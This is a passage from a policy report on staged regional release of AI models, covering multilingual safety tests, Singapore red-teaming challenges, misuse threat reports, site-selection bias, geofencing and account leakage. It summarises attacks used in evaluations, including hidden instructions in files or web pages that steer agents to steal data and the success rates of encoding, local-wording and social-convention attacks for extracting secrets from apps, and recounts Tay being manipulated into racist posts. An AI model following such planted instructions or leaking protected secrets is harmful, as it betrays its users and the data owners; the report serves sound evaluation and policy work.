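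The third exercise included tests of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the exercise. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

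One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the first model, and no language was consistently safer across the risks. The samples were too small to show whether any language was safer. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40 per cent, chance can move a result by about eight percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each model only once in each language.

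The pass rate also measures more than safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In Telugu, one model answered in the right language only about half the time, so a low score there may partly reflect poor Telugu. The evidence for a language gap is therefore much stronger for chatbots than for agents.

None of these tests covered the models that companies released in autumn 2026. A developer can use the results to choose which languages to test most thoroughly, but it has to measure its own model's failure rates.

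### Singapore's regional challenges

A translated list of harmful requests can only test for harms that were on the original list. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for harms that such lists miss. Most were specialists in language, society or culture with no particular background in AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

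Before the challenge, each country's group ranked the prejudices that concerned it most. The Indian group added caste to the list and the South Korean group added physical appearance. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam often works against the young. Participants then tried to get biased answers from four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and in a regional language. The organisers asked them to write as ordinary users would, without tricks.

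One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes. A tester in Chicago would probably not have noticed the stereotypes. A Thai participant gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom, and the model repeated it as a description of stubborn old women. Only someone who knew the idiom could tell that it usually refers to a person with experience.

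Participants flagged 829 answers in English and 1,380 in regional languages. Trained annotators agreed that 49.2 per cent of the flagged English answers and 67.2 per cent of the flagged regional-language answers were biased. These percentages cover only the answers that participants flagged, so they are not overall failure rates. IMDA warns that participants' language skills affected the results. Participants may have been better at recognising bias in the language they knew best.

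Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on the country, even when the language is the same. In the joint exercise by the safety institutes, Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was no longer a valid test of copyright violation because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

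In January 2026, IMDA held a second challenge, this time on leaks of protected data. More than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract a secret from each of seven simulated apps, which ran on Google's Gemma 3 or on SEA-LION, a model from AI Singapore. They faced the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded, by type of attack:

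| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request behind local wording or another language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changing spelling or encoding | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using social conventions such as politeness or authority | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a technical or work task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The apps were much weaker in regional languages than in English when attackers changed spelling or encoding, but there was little difference when attackers presented the request as a work task. Attacks that used social conventions succeeded less often in regional languages. Because everybody attempted the same tasks in both languages, experience from one may have helped them in the other.

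Participants' observations show why a list of attacks from one country may be of little use in another. The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness and solved its easy tasks within half an hour, but had much less success when it tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean participants found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. Very formal wording worked for one Japanese participant because it made the request resemble an official instruction.

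According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get a secret out of an app in English, while a simple question in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, worked immediately. But one quick success doesn't establish how often an attack works. IMDA's full report also describes a simple Khmer question that revealed one secret but not another, even though only the secret had changed.

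### Where attackers and their victims are

These exercises all used recruited testers, so they can't show who in a country would misuse a model, what those people would want from it or where their victims would be. The main public evidence on those questions comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have detected and stopped.

State espionage usually crosses borders. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reports that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among government-backed hackers. Their uses included researching defence organisations and software flaws. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese operation that used Claude over nine months in attacks on Vietnamese critical infrastructure. A regional release in Vietnam would have been a poor way to find that operation because its users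 were outside the country.

Fraudsters can reach victims in many countries from one place. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then asked them for money. It used ChatGPT to translate its messages into languages including Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. A developer that counted only complaints from Cambodia would miss most of the harm. Anthropic's August report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to obtain and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. The victims were the employers, and much of what the workers asked Claude to do was ordinary office work.

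Influence operations can be foreign or domestic. Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of Gemini that Google linked to such operations. OpenAI found a marketing company in the Philippines producing large numbers of comments about Philippine politics. A regional stage in the Philippines could catch such an operation if local reviewers knew enough about the country's parties to notice that hundreds of accounts were praising the same politician.

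Sexual imagery is harder to compare from these reports because they deal mainly with text and code. Anthropic's reports help little here, since Claude doesn't generate photographic images. Someone who makes a fake nude of a private person usually needs photographs of the victim and a reason to target them, so the two will often know each other and live in the same country. A regional stage should reveal more about this kind of abuse than about espionage, because the users, the victims and the police who receive complaints are more likely to be in the same country.

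### Why threat reports do not give base rates

The base rate of a kind of misuse in a country is the share of all users there who attempt it. Developers can't calculate this from threat reports, which cover only cases that a company detected, investigated and chose to publish, and which seldom include the company's number of accounts in each country.

OpenAI thought that four of the ten cases in its June report probably began in China. This does not mean that 40 per cent of misuse comes from China, or that users there are more likely than others to be attackers. Investigators more easily find groups they have followed for years, and they may publish a case because it is unusual or helps other companies defend themselves.

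A low count can also mean attackers are avoiding detection. Google saw little use of Gemini by Russian state hackers, and suggested they might be avoiding Western services to escape monitoring, or running models on their own machines. A developer that saw few Russian attacks during a limited release would also find the low number hard to explain.

An account's apparent country may also be wrong. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer their chatbots in China, Iran or North Korea, so attackers there had to appear to be somewhere else, for example by disguising their location or buying another person's account. The companies traced some operations to their real origin by combining clues such as language, targets and technical infrastructure, but they can't do this for every suspicious account. The number of abusive accounts that seem to be in Singapore therefore depends partly on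 how easily outsiders can get a Singaporean account.

### What a developer can learn before it has users in a country

Translated tests can show whether a model refuses known harmful requests in another language, and whether its classifiers and automated judges still work. They don't require a release in any country. Because attackers anywhere can use translation tools, a developer should, before the first regional stage of the release, run these tests in every language the model can understand. It should also have fluent speakers rewrite the most important prompts, because machine translation can make an attack look weaker than it is.

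Developers need people who know a country to find harms that depend on its names, idioms, laws or prejudices. They can invite these people to test the model before release, as IMDA did, without opening it to the public. A small group will still miss a lot. Five people from India can't represent all of the country's languages and regions, and experts may not write like teenagers or fraudsters.

Even good local testers can't replace real users. Testers in Nairobi can show that a model will write a convincing fake message from a mobile-money service, but not whether Kenyan fraudsters would want the model's help, since they may already have templates that work just as well. A small group of testers also can't reproduce a crowd whose members encourage one another. Such a crowd led Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, although the company's Chinese chatbot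 XiaoIce had been running since 2014.

Safeguards may also block too much in one language and not in another. A filter may treat a Swahili word as a threat when people mostly use it in jokes or football commentary. Translators working from an English list of harmful requests would have no reason to include those sentences, but users would send them from the first day.

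## Choosing the first countries so that results carry over

After testing its model with translated prompts and local experts, a developer has to decide which country's public gets it first. It wants a country where a failure would do little harm and whose results will hold in other countries, but few countries meet both criteria.

### What makes a good first country

For results to carry over, the first country should resemble the countries that come later in the languages people write in, the messaging apps and payment systems they use, and what they want from the model. These similarities matter more than population and income, which are a poor guide. If most people in the first country use the model on a work laptop, the developer will learn little about a country where most people use it on a phone and share its answers in family group chats.

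The country also needs enough capable attackers to test the safeguards. Releasing in a country with few fraudsters and few people who break chatbots for fun limits the damage but reveals few attacks, so a month without incidents there is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Developers can't count attackers in advance, because threat reports don't provide base rates. They have to use rougher signs, such as police figures for online fraud or the number of accounts they have closed in that country for abusing older models.

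Testing in a country with several languages covers more of what the developer will meet later, but only if the developer has staff who can read the reports. Suppose a developer releases its model in Peru with forty reviewers who read Spanish and one who reads Quechua. Complaints in Quechua will pile up unreviewed, so the number of confirmed incidents in that language will look low.

Legal reach means being able to get help from the police, ask a court to identify an account holder, and lawfully keep and read the logs. It makes a test safer and easier to investigate. But attackers who expect the police to find them may hold back, which would make the country less like later ones where they don't expect to be caught.

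The same failure can also do far more harm in some countries than in others. A faked recording of a politician might cause brief embarrassment in one country but start a riot in another. A developer could avoid testing in countries that are about to hold elections, but it would then release the model globally without having seen how people misuse it during an election.

A developer would do better to treat fluent reviewers, legal reach and a tolerable level of harm as minimum requirements than to score each country on all these criteria and add up the points. In a total score, a large number of attackers could make up for having nobody to read the reports. Among the countries that meet the requirements, the developer can choose those with the most attackers and the closest resemblance to the countries where it will release later. If no country meets them, the developer isn't ready for a regional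 stage.

### XiaoIce and Tay

Microsoft's chatbots XiaoIce and Tay are the best-known case of a success in one country that didn't carry over to another. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, which was made for casual conversation, in China in May 2014. Within 72 hours, people had added it to 1.5 million chat groups, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. Microsoft (2016), in *Learning from Tay’s introduction*, put XiaoIce's users in China at some 40 million. But Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, describes the 40 million as followers on the social network Weibo, of whom 15 million chatted with it.

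Microsoft wanted to know whether a similar chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture. On 23 March 2016 it launched Tay, built for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and several other apps. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company had run stress tests and user studies and added filters. Tay was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had exploited this by feeding it abuse. Tay repeated what they wrote and then produced racist posts of its own, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't explain what it was.

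The two chatbots differed in several ways besides country, but many people thought the country explained their different results. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce. Censors delete offensive messages, and users who fear losing their accounts are careful about what they write. Vanian made much the same argument. This explanation is plausible, but Bright presented it as an intuition.

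The two chatbots may have handled their users' words differently. Tay was repeating its users' insults within hours of its launch. Until 2017, XiaoIce chose its replies from a database of existing conversations. By 2018, when Zhou and colleagues described the system, software removed inappropriate or out-of-character material before a conversation entered the database. If Microsoft already did this in 2016, a user's insult would have had to pass a filter before XiaoIce could repeat it to others.

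The platforms differed too, though perhaps less than it seems. On Twitter, strangers could attack Tay in public and show one another what worked, whereas many people used XiaoIce in chat groups. But XiaoIce was also on Weibo, where posts are public, so public exposure alone can't explain what happened to Tay. Microsoft had also been correcting XiaoIce for almost two years by the time Tay launched. It gave both chatbots the manner of a teenage girl, so their characters were fairly similar.

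Microsoft later took the XiaoIce design to other countries, launching in Japan in August 2015, the US in August 2016, and India and Indonesia in August 2017, according to Zhou and colleagues. In the US it ran on Facebook Messenger, where one American kept a conversation going for almost 24 hours. Zhou and colleagues mention no failure of the US version, which suggests that American users alone were not enough to ruin a chatbot. However, they worked for Microsoft and were describing a successful product, and Messenger conversations are more private than Twitter posts.

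The change of country probably contributed to Tay's failure, but nobody can say how much, because Microsoft changed the product and the platform at the same time. Chatbot designers outside Microsoft thought the company should have foreseen the attack regardless of the country. XiaoIce's 40 million users were good evidence that people enjoyed talking to a chatbot like this. But Microsoft could learn little from them about a coordinated attack, and another 40 million users in China might not have changed that.

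### Why early sites mislead

Tay and XiaoIce are only one pair, but economists have studied the same problem across many places. They call it site-selection bias, which occurs when the places that try something first differ from later ones in ways that affect the result.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this bias in an American energy-saving programme. A company called Opower posted letters to households that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and gave tips for using less. At each site, Opower chose the recipients at random so that it could measure the letters' effect there. By February 2013, 111 of these trials had covered 8.6 million households served by 58 electricity companies.

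Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101. The letters reduced electricity use by an average of 1.71 per cent at the first ten sites but by only 1.26 per cent at the later ones. The letters were much the same everywhere, so the difference must have come mostly from the places and the people.

Opower's founders first called their personal contacts, then other companies they thought might be interested. The companies that joined early tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded areas, where people responded more to the letters. Many also began with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut. Allcott doesn't criticise these choices, since it makes sense to begin where a programme works best, but it is a mistake to expect the same results everywhere else.

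He tried two ways of adjusting the early results for differences between households. One gave more weight to the kinds of household that were more common at later sites, and its prediction was still 0.41 percentage points too high, or about a third above the true figure. The other assumed that savings changed linearly with each household characteristic, and its prediction was 0.66 points too high, worse than with no adjustment. More of the later households had electric heating, and such homes saved more, so this adjustment raised the prediction. But other differences, which the household data didn't capture, had reduced the savings. In a nationwide programme, the two errors would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million and $920 million.

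Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. A later study found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

An AI developer makes the same kind of choice when it starts in a country where it has its best reviewers, good contacts with the police and safeguards tested in the local language. Attacks will probably succeed less often there than in later countries. The bias can also go the other way if the first country has unusually skilled attackers. The developer will then overestimate the risk elsewhere, which is safer than underestimating it but may delay release there unnecessarily.

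### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting corrects for a known difference in the mix of users or attacks between two countries. The developer measures how often attacks succeed within each group, such as each language, and then combines those rates in the proportions it expects in the next country:

*predicted success rate = sum over groups of (group's share of attacks in the new country × success rate for that group in the test)*

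Suppose attacks on a model succeed 2 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in another language. These numbers are invented, but real tests have found larger gaps. Suppose also that 95 per cent of attacks in the test country are in English, but only 20 per cent are in the next country, where people attack the model four times as often.

| | Test country | Next country |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in English | 95% | 20% |
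| Attacks in the other language | 5% | 80% |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2.5% | 10% |
| Attacks per million conversations | 50 | 200 |
| Successful attacks per million conversations | 1.25 | 20 |

The success rate for the next country is 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 12%, or 10 per cent, which is four times the test country's rate even though the model and its safeguards are the same. Because there are also four times as many attacks, the number that succeed rises sixteenfold, from 1.25 to 20 per million conversations. A developer that applied the test country's 2.5 per cent to the next country would greatly underestimate the harm, even if it had predicted the number of attacks correctly.

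Reweighting only works if every important group appears in the test. If nobody in the test country attacked the model in the other language, the developer has no success rate for those attacks to put into the formula. It would know that English attacks contribute 0.4 percentage points to the next country's rate, but attacks in the other language could add anything from 0 to 80 points, and only new data could narrow that range. Having very little data on a group is almost as bad. After ten million conversations in the test country, the developer would have seen about 25 attacks in the other language, of which perhaps three succeeded. The true success rate for those attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent, so the prediction for the next country would range from about 3 to 25 per cent.

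The success rate within each group must also be the same in both countries. If English-speaking attackers in the next country are more skilled, or share a jailbreak that nobody used in the test, the 2 per cent figure will be wrong there. Allcott's reweighting probably failed for a similar reason, because households that looked alike in his data responded differently at different sites. A developer can adjust for more characteristics, such as the platform or the type of attack, but only if it has measured them.

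The developer also has to know the mix in the next country before it opens the model there. It can estimate this from older models already on sale, although a novel capability may attract different people. Outsiders can't check the estimate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that none published detailed statistics on how much people use their main model.

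### One country, several countries or a random share

Testing in one country is the cheapest option, and it lets the developer concentrate its reviewers there and react quickly. But the developer will not know which results are specific to that country, because it has no results from elsewhere to compare them with.

Results carry over better if the developer starts with several contrasting countries. It might choose a rich English-speaking country, a poorer one where people switch between several languages, and one with a large fraud industry, as long as each meets the minimum requirements. If attacks in English succeed 2 per cent of the time in one country and 6 per cent in another, language doesn't fully explain the success rate, and reweighting by language alone will fail. The developer can also use the results from two of the countries to predict those in the third before looking at them.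 But even if that prediction is accurate, predictions for later countries may not be, since the early ones may all share something the later ones lack, such as a company office.

Deliberately choosing contrasting countries is more reliable than choosing countries at random. Random selection would, in theory, remove site-selection bias, but it is hard to carry out. Allcott mentions an evaluation of American job-training programmes whose designers hoped to draw sites at random from 20 groups based on size, region and quality. They approached 200 sites, and only 16 agreed to take part. An AI developer would have a similar problem, because laws and a lack of reviewers would rule out many countries. With only three places to fill, a random draw could also easily produce three similar countries.

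A developer can measure how much misuse a new model adds within a country by giving it to a random half of the people who sign up, giving the rest an older model, and comparing misuse in the two groups. This works because the season, the news and the country's mix of attackers affect both groups alike. The comparison is imperfect, since an attacker who gets the old model can open another account, and people in the two groups can share jailbreaks. Random assignment also doesn't by itself make results carry over to other countries. All 111 of Opower's trials assigned households at random, and the early ones still gave a misleading picture of the later ones.

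Random assignment within each of a few contrasting countries combines the two approaches and gives the most useful results for the number of people exposed. If the likely harm is tolerable, the developer can then open the model to a small random share of accounts everywhere else, which may reveal languages and attacks that no test country had. Google's stated practice is somewhat similar. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Google may start with internal testing, move on to trusted testers outside the company, and then open a model to a small portion of its users. But the example it gives is Gemini Ultra users, who are on a premium plan and so are not a random sample of users.

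### Who carries the risk and who waits

A test may be hardest to justify in the countries best suited to it. Facebook faced this problem when it tested a change to its news feed, the main page of posts that each user sees. On 19 October 2017, it limited the feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka to friends' posts and advertisements. It moved posts by news outlets, charities, political parties and businesses to a separate page called Explore, unless their publishers paid for promotion.

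Most news organisations in the six countries lost reach almost at once, a fall that Nieman Lab called "precipitous". In Cambodia, the change hurt small businesses, charities and political groups that couldn't afford to pay, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017). Facebook replied that it was testing whether people preferred separate places for personal and public posts, and that it had no plans to extend the test, Business Standard reported.

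Facebook ended the test at the beginning of March 2018, after more than four months. People it surveyed said they were less satisfied with what they saw, and that two feeds didn't help them connect with friends and family. The test worked as an experiment, since Facebook got an unwelcome result and acted on it. But the company also reported feedback that it had made important information harder to reach and had not explained the test clearly, according to News First's *Facebook ends Explore Feed trial* (2018). The test is a precedent for testing by country, and also a warning about how to do it. Facebook surveyed readers, but much of the damage fell on newspapers and charities, which had no say in whether the test went ahead.

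A model that fraudsters use would raise a similar problem. Its users can agree to take part in a test, but a pensioner who receives a fraudulent message from one of them can't, because nobody can ask everyone in a country for permission. A developer can at least announce the test in the local languages, and consult consumer groups and the police beforehand. It should also give people without an account a way to report harm, and decide before the launch how it will compensate victims.

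A line in the terms of service isn't enough for users. Most of Opower's households did not know that they were part of an experiment, and only about 0.6 per cent of those who got letters opted out in the first year. People may have been happy with the letters, or few may have been willing to phone the electricity company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, argues that asking people to opt out of having their personal data used favours developers, and that people should be able to withdraw consent they gave before they knew how a company would use their data. In a staged release, users should be able to leave the test and go back to an older model without losing their accounts.

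The developer can say openly that the release is a test and keep its detection methods secret. Some attackers may then save their best methods until the model is available everywhere, but they would probably guess that it was a test anyway, because a launch in three countries is hard to hide.

People in the countries that wait also go without a useful product, or without a defence that others already have, but the developer should have fixed some of the faults by the time they get the model. These trade-offs are unfair if the order never changes. If a company always tests in poorer countries and then sells a safer product in richer ones, the poorer countries bear the harm for everyone else. If it always starts in the US, people elsewhere always wait, and they get safeguards that the company adjusted to American users. Rotating the first countries would spread the risks and delays. It would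 also help results carry over, because the developer would gather evidence from more kinds of places over several releases.

### Whether a neutral board should choose

A developer that chooses its own early testers has reasons to pick friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends giving the choice to a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board" or government auditors. This would protect developers from accusations of favouritism and of manipulating how the public sees their products. It would also reassure testers, who might otherwise keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. A board could also make sure testers came from a wider range of professions and parts of society.

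In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) describe how a similar board could work. The developer announces which model is available and what research it would like to see. A researcher submits a short proposal covering the aim, the access needed and how to manage the risks. At least three board members review it, one of them from the developer, and the board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer makes the final decision, but others can see if it ignores the recommendation. Members would come from universities, companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues wanted developers to take part without dominating, because the public wouldn't trust a board run by developers, and a board without any might have little effect.

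Their board deals only with researchers, and they explicitly exclude releasing a model to users for testing. Choosing countries is harder. A researcher applies for access and can describe the risks of one project, whereas a country's public hasn't applied for anything, and it isn't obvious who could speak for it. The board would also need the developer's private figures on reviewers, abuse and server capacity to judge whether a country was suitable. It would have to work quickly too, since a three-month selection process could last longer than the test.

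Neutrality can also conflict with the purpose of a stage. If the stage is meant to give defenders a head start, the developer wants to favour those who will do the most good. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, sets out three ways to choose which software developers get a model early. The loosest is an open beta for all security developers. A narrower one selects those able to build and spread products that meet a specific need among defenders, and the strictest admits only those serving the highest-priority sectors. None of these would produce a representative group of users. A board could apply any of them fairly, but only after someone had decided the stage's purpose.

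The proposal is therefore strongest for red-teamers and outside researchers, because findings are less credible when the company picks the people who produce them. For countries, a board could have a more limited role. The developer would publish its minimum requirements and a list of the countries that met them. The board would check the list, add suitable countries the developer had left out, and object if the same countries kept bearing the risk. The developer would still make the final choice, since it has to staff the test and answer for any harm, but it would have to give its reasons publicly.

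## Drawing and enforcing the boundary of a limited release

Once a developer has chosen the first countries for a release, it has to keep out people in other countries. It infers each person's location from details of their connection and account, any of which can be misleading.

### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country where the connection seems to reach the internet | Company networks, roaming phones and privacy services can make users appear to be elsewhere |
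| Phone number | The country whose phone company issued the number | People keep old numbers after they move, or lend them |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued the card | Migrants often keep cards from home, and many people have no card |
| Billing entity | The paying company's country of registration | Its staff and customers may be anywhere |
| Identity document | The holder's name and the state that issued the document | The holder may live abroad or hand the account to someone else |
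| Cloud region | The location of the data centre that runs the model | Customers can choose a data centre far from their users |

A developer can look up the network address of every request in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries, without asking the user for anything. This works well for most home broadband, but an employee in Porto whose company sends all its traffic through London will appear to be in London.

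Phone numbers and bank cards are harder to obtain than an internet connection, so requiring them deters casual outsiders. But they mostly show where someone signed up for them, which may not be where they live now. A Filipino nurse in Dublin, for example, may still use a number and a bank card from Manila.

A developer can require users to pass several checks, but this will also turn away more genuine residents. If three checks each wrongly reject 5 per cent of residents and their errors are independent, requiring all three would reject about 14 per cent. Recent migrants, teenagers and people without bank accounts would fail most often, so the cohort would be richer and more settled than the country as a whole. This is a small-scale version of the site-selection bias that Allcott found between places.

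An identity document is the best evidence of who opened an account, but it can't show who is using the account now. As Solaiman points out, a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords. Document checks also make the developer, or a firm it hires, responsible for many passport scans, which will keep some honest people away. It makes sense to ask for documents only when someone wants a riskier function, such as help with finding security flaws.

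Users who reach a model through a business customer are harder to locate. A developer that sells access through an API may know only the company that pays. If a Portuguese firm builds a travel app on the model, the people typing into it could be in Angola. The developer would have to require the firm by contract to limit its own users, and then ask for some proof that it had. The cloud region determines where the computing happens, which can matter for privacy law, but it doesn't show where the request came from.

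### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

"Available in Portugal" can mean several things. A Brazilian engineer might live in Lisbon, work for the Portuguese branch of a Chinese company and be spending this week in Madrid. A rule based on location would cut her off this week, but one based on residence would not. A rule admitting only Portuguese nationals would exclude her even when she was in Lisbon. If the developer barred Chinese-owned companies, her employer would lose its account but she could keep her personal one.

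Developers and governments have also drawn the boundary by ownership and nationality. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the country, according to NDTV Profit. Geofencing can't enforce either kind of rule, because a network address doesn't identify a person's nationality or a company's owners.

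For a test of misuse, residence is usually the most useful boundary. People's banks, messaging apps, languages and acquaintances affect what they do with a model and whom they can harm, and these depend more on where people live than on where they are at the moment. Current location is easier to check, so a developer will probably use it as a proxy for residence. This is reasonable in a country with few visitors and few emigrants, but less so in Dubai, where most residents are foreign nationals and many people are passing through.

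### Evidence of leakage

If a model's weights leak, its developer can no longer control who uses it. This happened to Stability AI 12 days into its hosted release of Stable Diffusion. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years, so such research could not have finished before the leak.

Outsiders more often get into a hosted service, like the attackers from unsupported countries described in the 2025 threat reports, and the developer can at least close their accounts. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also described a network that resold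 access and ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

These are one company's figures about its competitors, and they cover only the accounts it caught. They also come from a service open in most of the world, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users in a small regional release would be outsiders. But a new model available in only one country would be a more tempting target than one available in a hundred. Even a tenth of those accounts would be a serious problem for a regional stage, since in the earlier example of a country with two million accounts, only about 100 belonged to people who would attempt serious harm.

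Vetting reduces the number of routes to unauthorized access, but it didn't keep outsiders from using Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group started using the model without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Project Glasswing began. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access. The group was not using the model for cyberattacks.

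Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* adds that the company had found no evidence that the activity spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. The known damage was slight, but the group had the model for at least two weeks while almost all of the world's defenders were still waiting for it, and Anthropic had not chosen the group or vetted its intentions. Checking each partner carefully isn't enough if a contractor's staff can also reach the model.

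### How leakage affects the test

Leakage exposes more people to the model than the developer planned for. The extra users may be few, but they are often the ones the developer is least prepared to deal with. The developer may have police contacts in the test country and reviewers who read its languages, but it probably has neither to help it deal with a fraudster on another continent whose victims live in a third country.

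Outsiders also distort the results, because people who go to some trouble to get in are more likely than ordinary users to intend misuse. Suppose a regional stage has 500,000 accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to outsiders whom the checks missed. If one local user in 2,000 attempts misuse, compared with one outsider in 20, the developer would see about 245 local attackers and 500 from elsewhere. About two-thirds of attackers would be outsiders, even though outsiders hold only 2 per cent of accounts. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

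A comparison between countries can then go wrong in either direction. Imagine two test countries with a million accounts each, where outsiders find it easier to get an account in Country A:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Local attackers | 50 | 150 |
| Outside attackers who appear local | 200 | 20 |
| Attackers the developer counts | 250 | 170 |

Country A looks worse even though Country B has three times as many local attackers. If the outsiders had preferred Country B, the developer would have counted 70 attackers in A and 350 in B, making a threefold difference look fivefold. Local attackers who use accounts that seem foreign may also be missing from their own country's total.

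Such errors might lead the developer to hire reviewers for the wrong language, delay a launch in a neighbouring country that it wrongly thinks resembles Country A, or treat honest users in Country A with too much suspicion.

A developer can estimate how many abusive accounts belong to people outside the test country by investigating a random sample, rather than only the cases that investigators found interesting, which are often the foreign ones. Suppose it examines 100 abusive accounts and traces 20 to the test country and 40 to other countries, but can't place the remaining 40. Outsiders then make up between 40 and 80 per cent of the sample. That range is wide, but taking every account's apparent country at face value would hide the uncertainty. The developer can also check whether the comparison between countries still holds when it counts only accounts with a verified identity document.

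Leakage affects some findings less than others. If a jailbreak in Hausa gets past the classifier, the developer has found a real weakness, even if the attacker was in Toronto and the account appeared to be Nigerian. Success rates for each language and type of attack are therefore fairly reliable, although skilled outsiders can push them up. Estimates of how many people in a country attempt misuse are much less reliable. A developer with a leaky boundary should decide whether to widen the release based mainly on the weaknesses found and the attack success rates.

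### Voluntary review in the United States

Governments can also influence who gets early access to a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

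The 30 days come before the model goes to these partners, which may happen well before its public release. The order doesn't set a length for the partner stage or require the government or the partners to report any particular result before the next step. It also explicitly creates no power to require a licence or approval for a new model. A developer could use the arrangement as an early-access stage with conditions for wider release, but it would have to set those conditions itself.

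The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers have little chance to challenge such a decision, partly because the order defines no standard for it. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while officials were still drafting the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first such request before a launch.

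On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, although the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

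Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed at that meeting. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, a limited number of employees could use the model, in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. These are sensible precautions after what happened with Mythos Preview. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which should make the findings more useful.

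It was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. If none can, a developer will learn little from the early cohort about how the model performs abroad, and foreign hospitals and power companies will get no head start.

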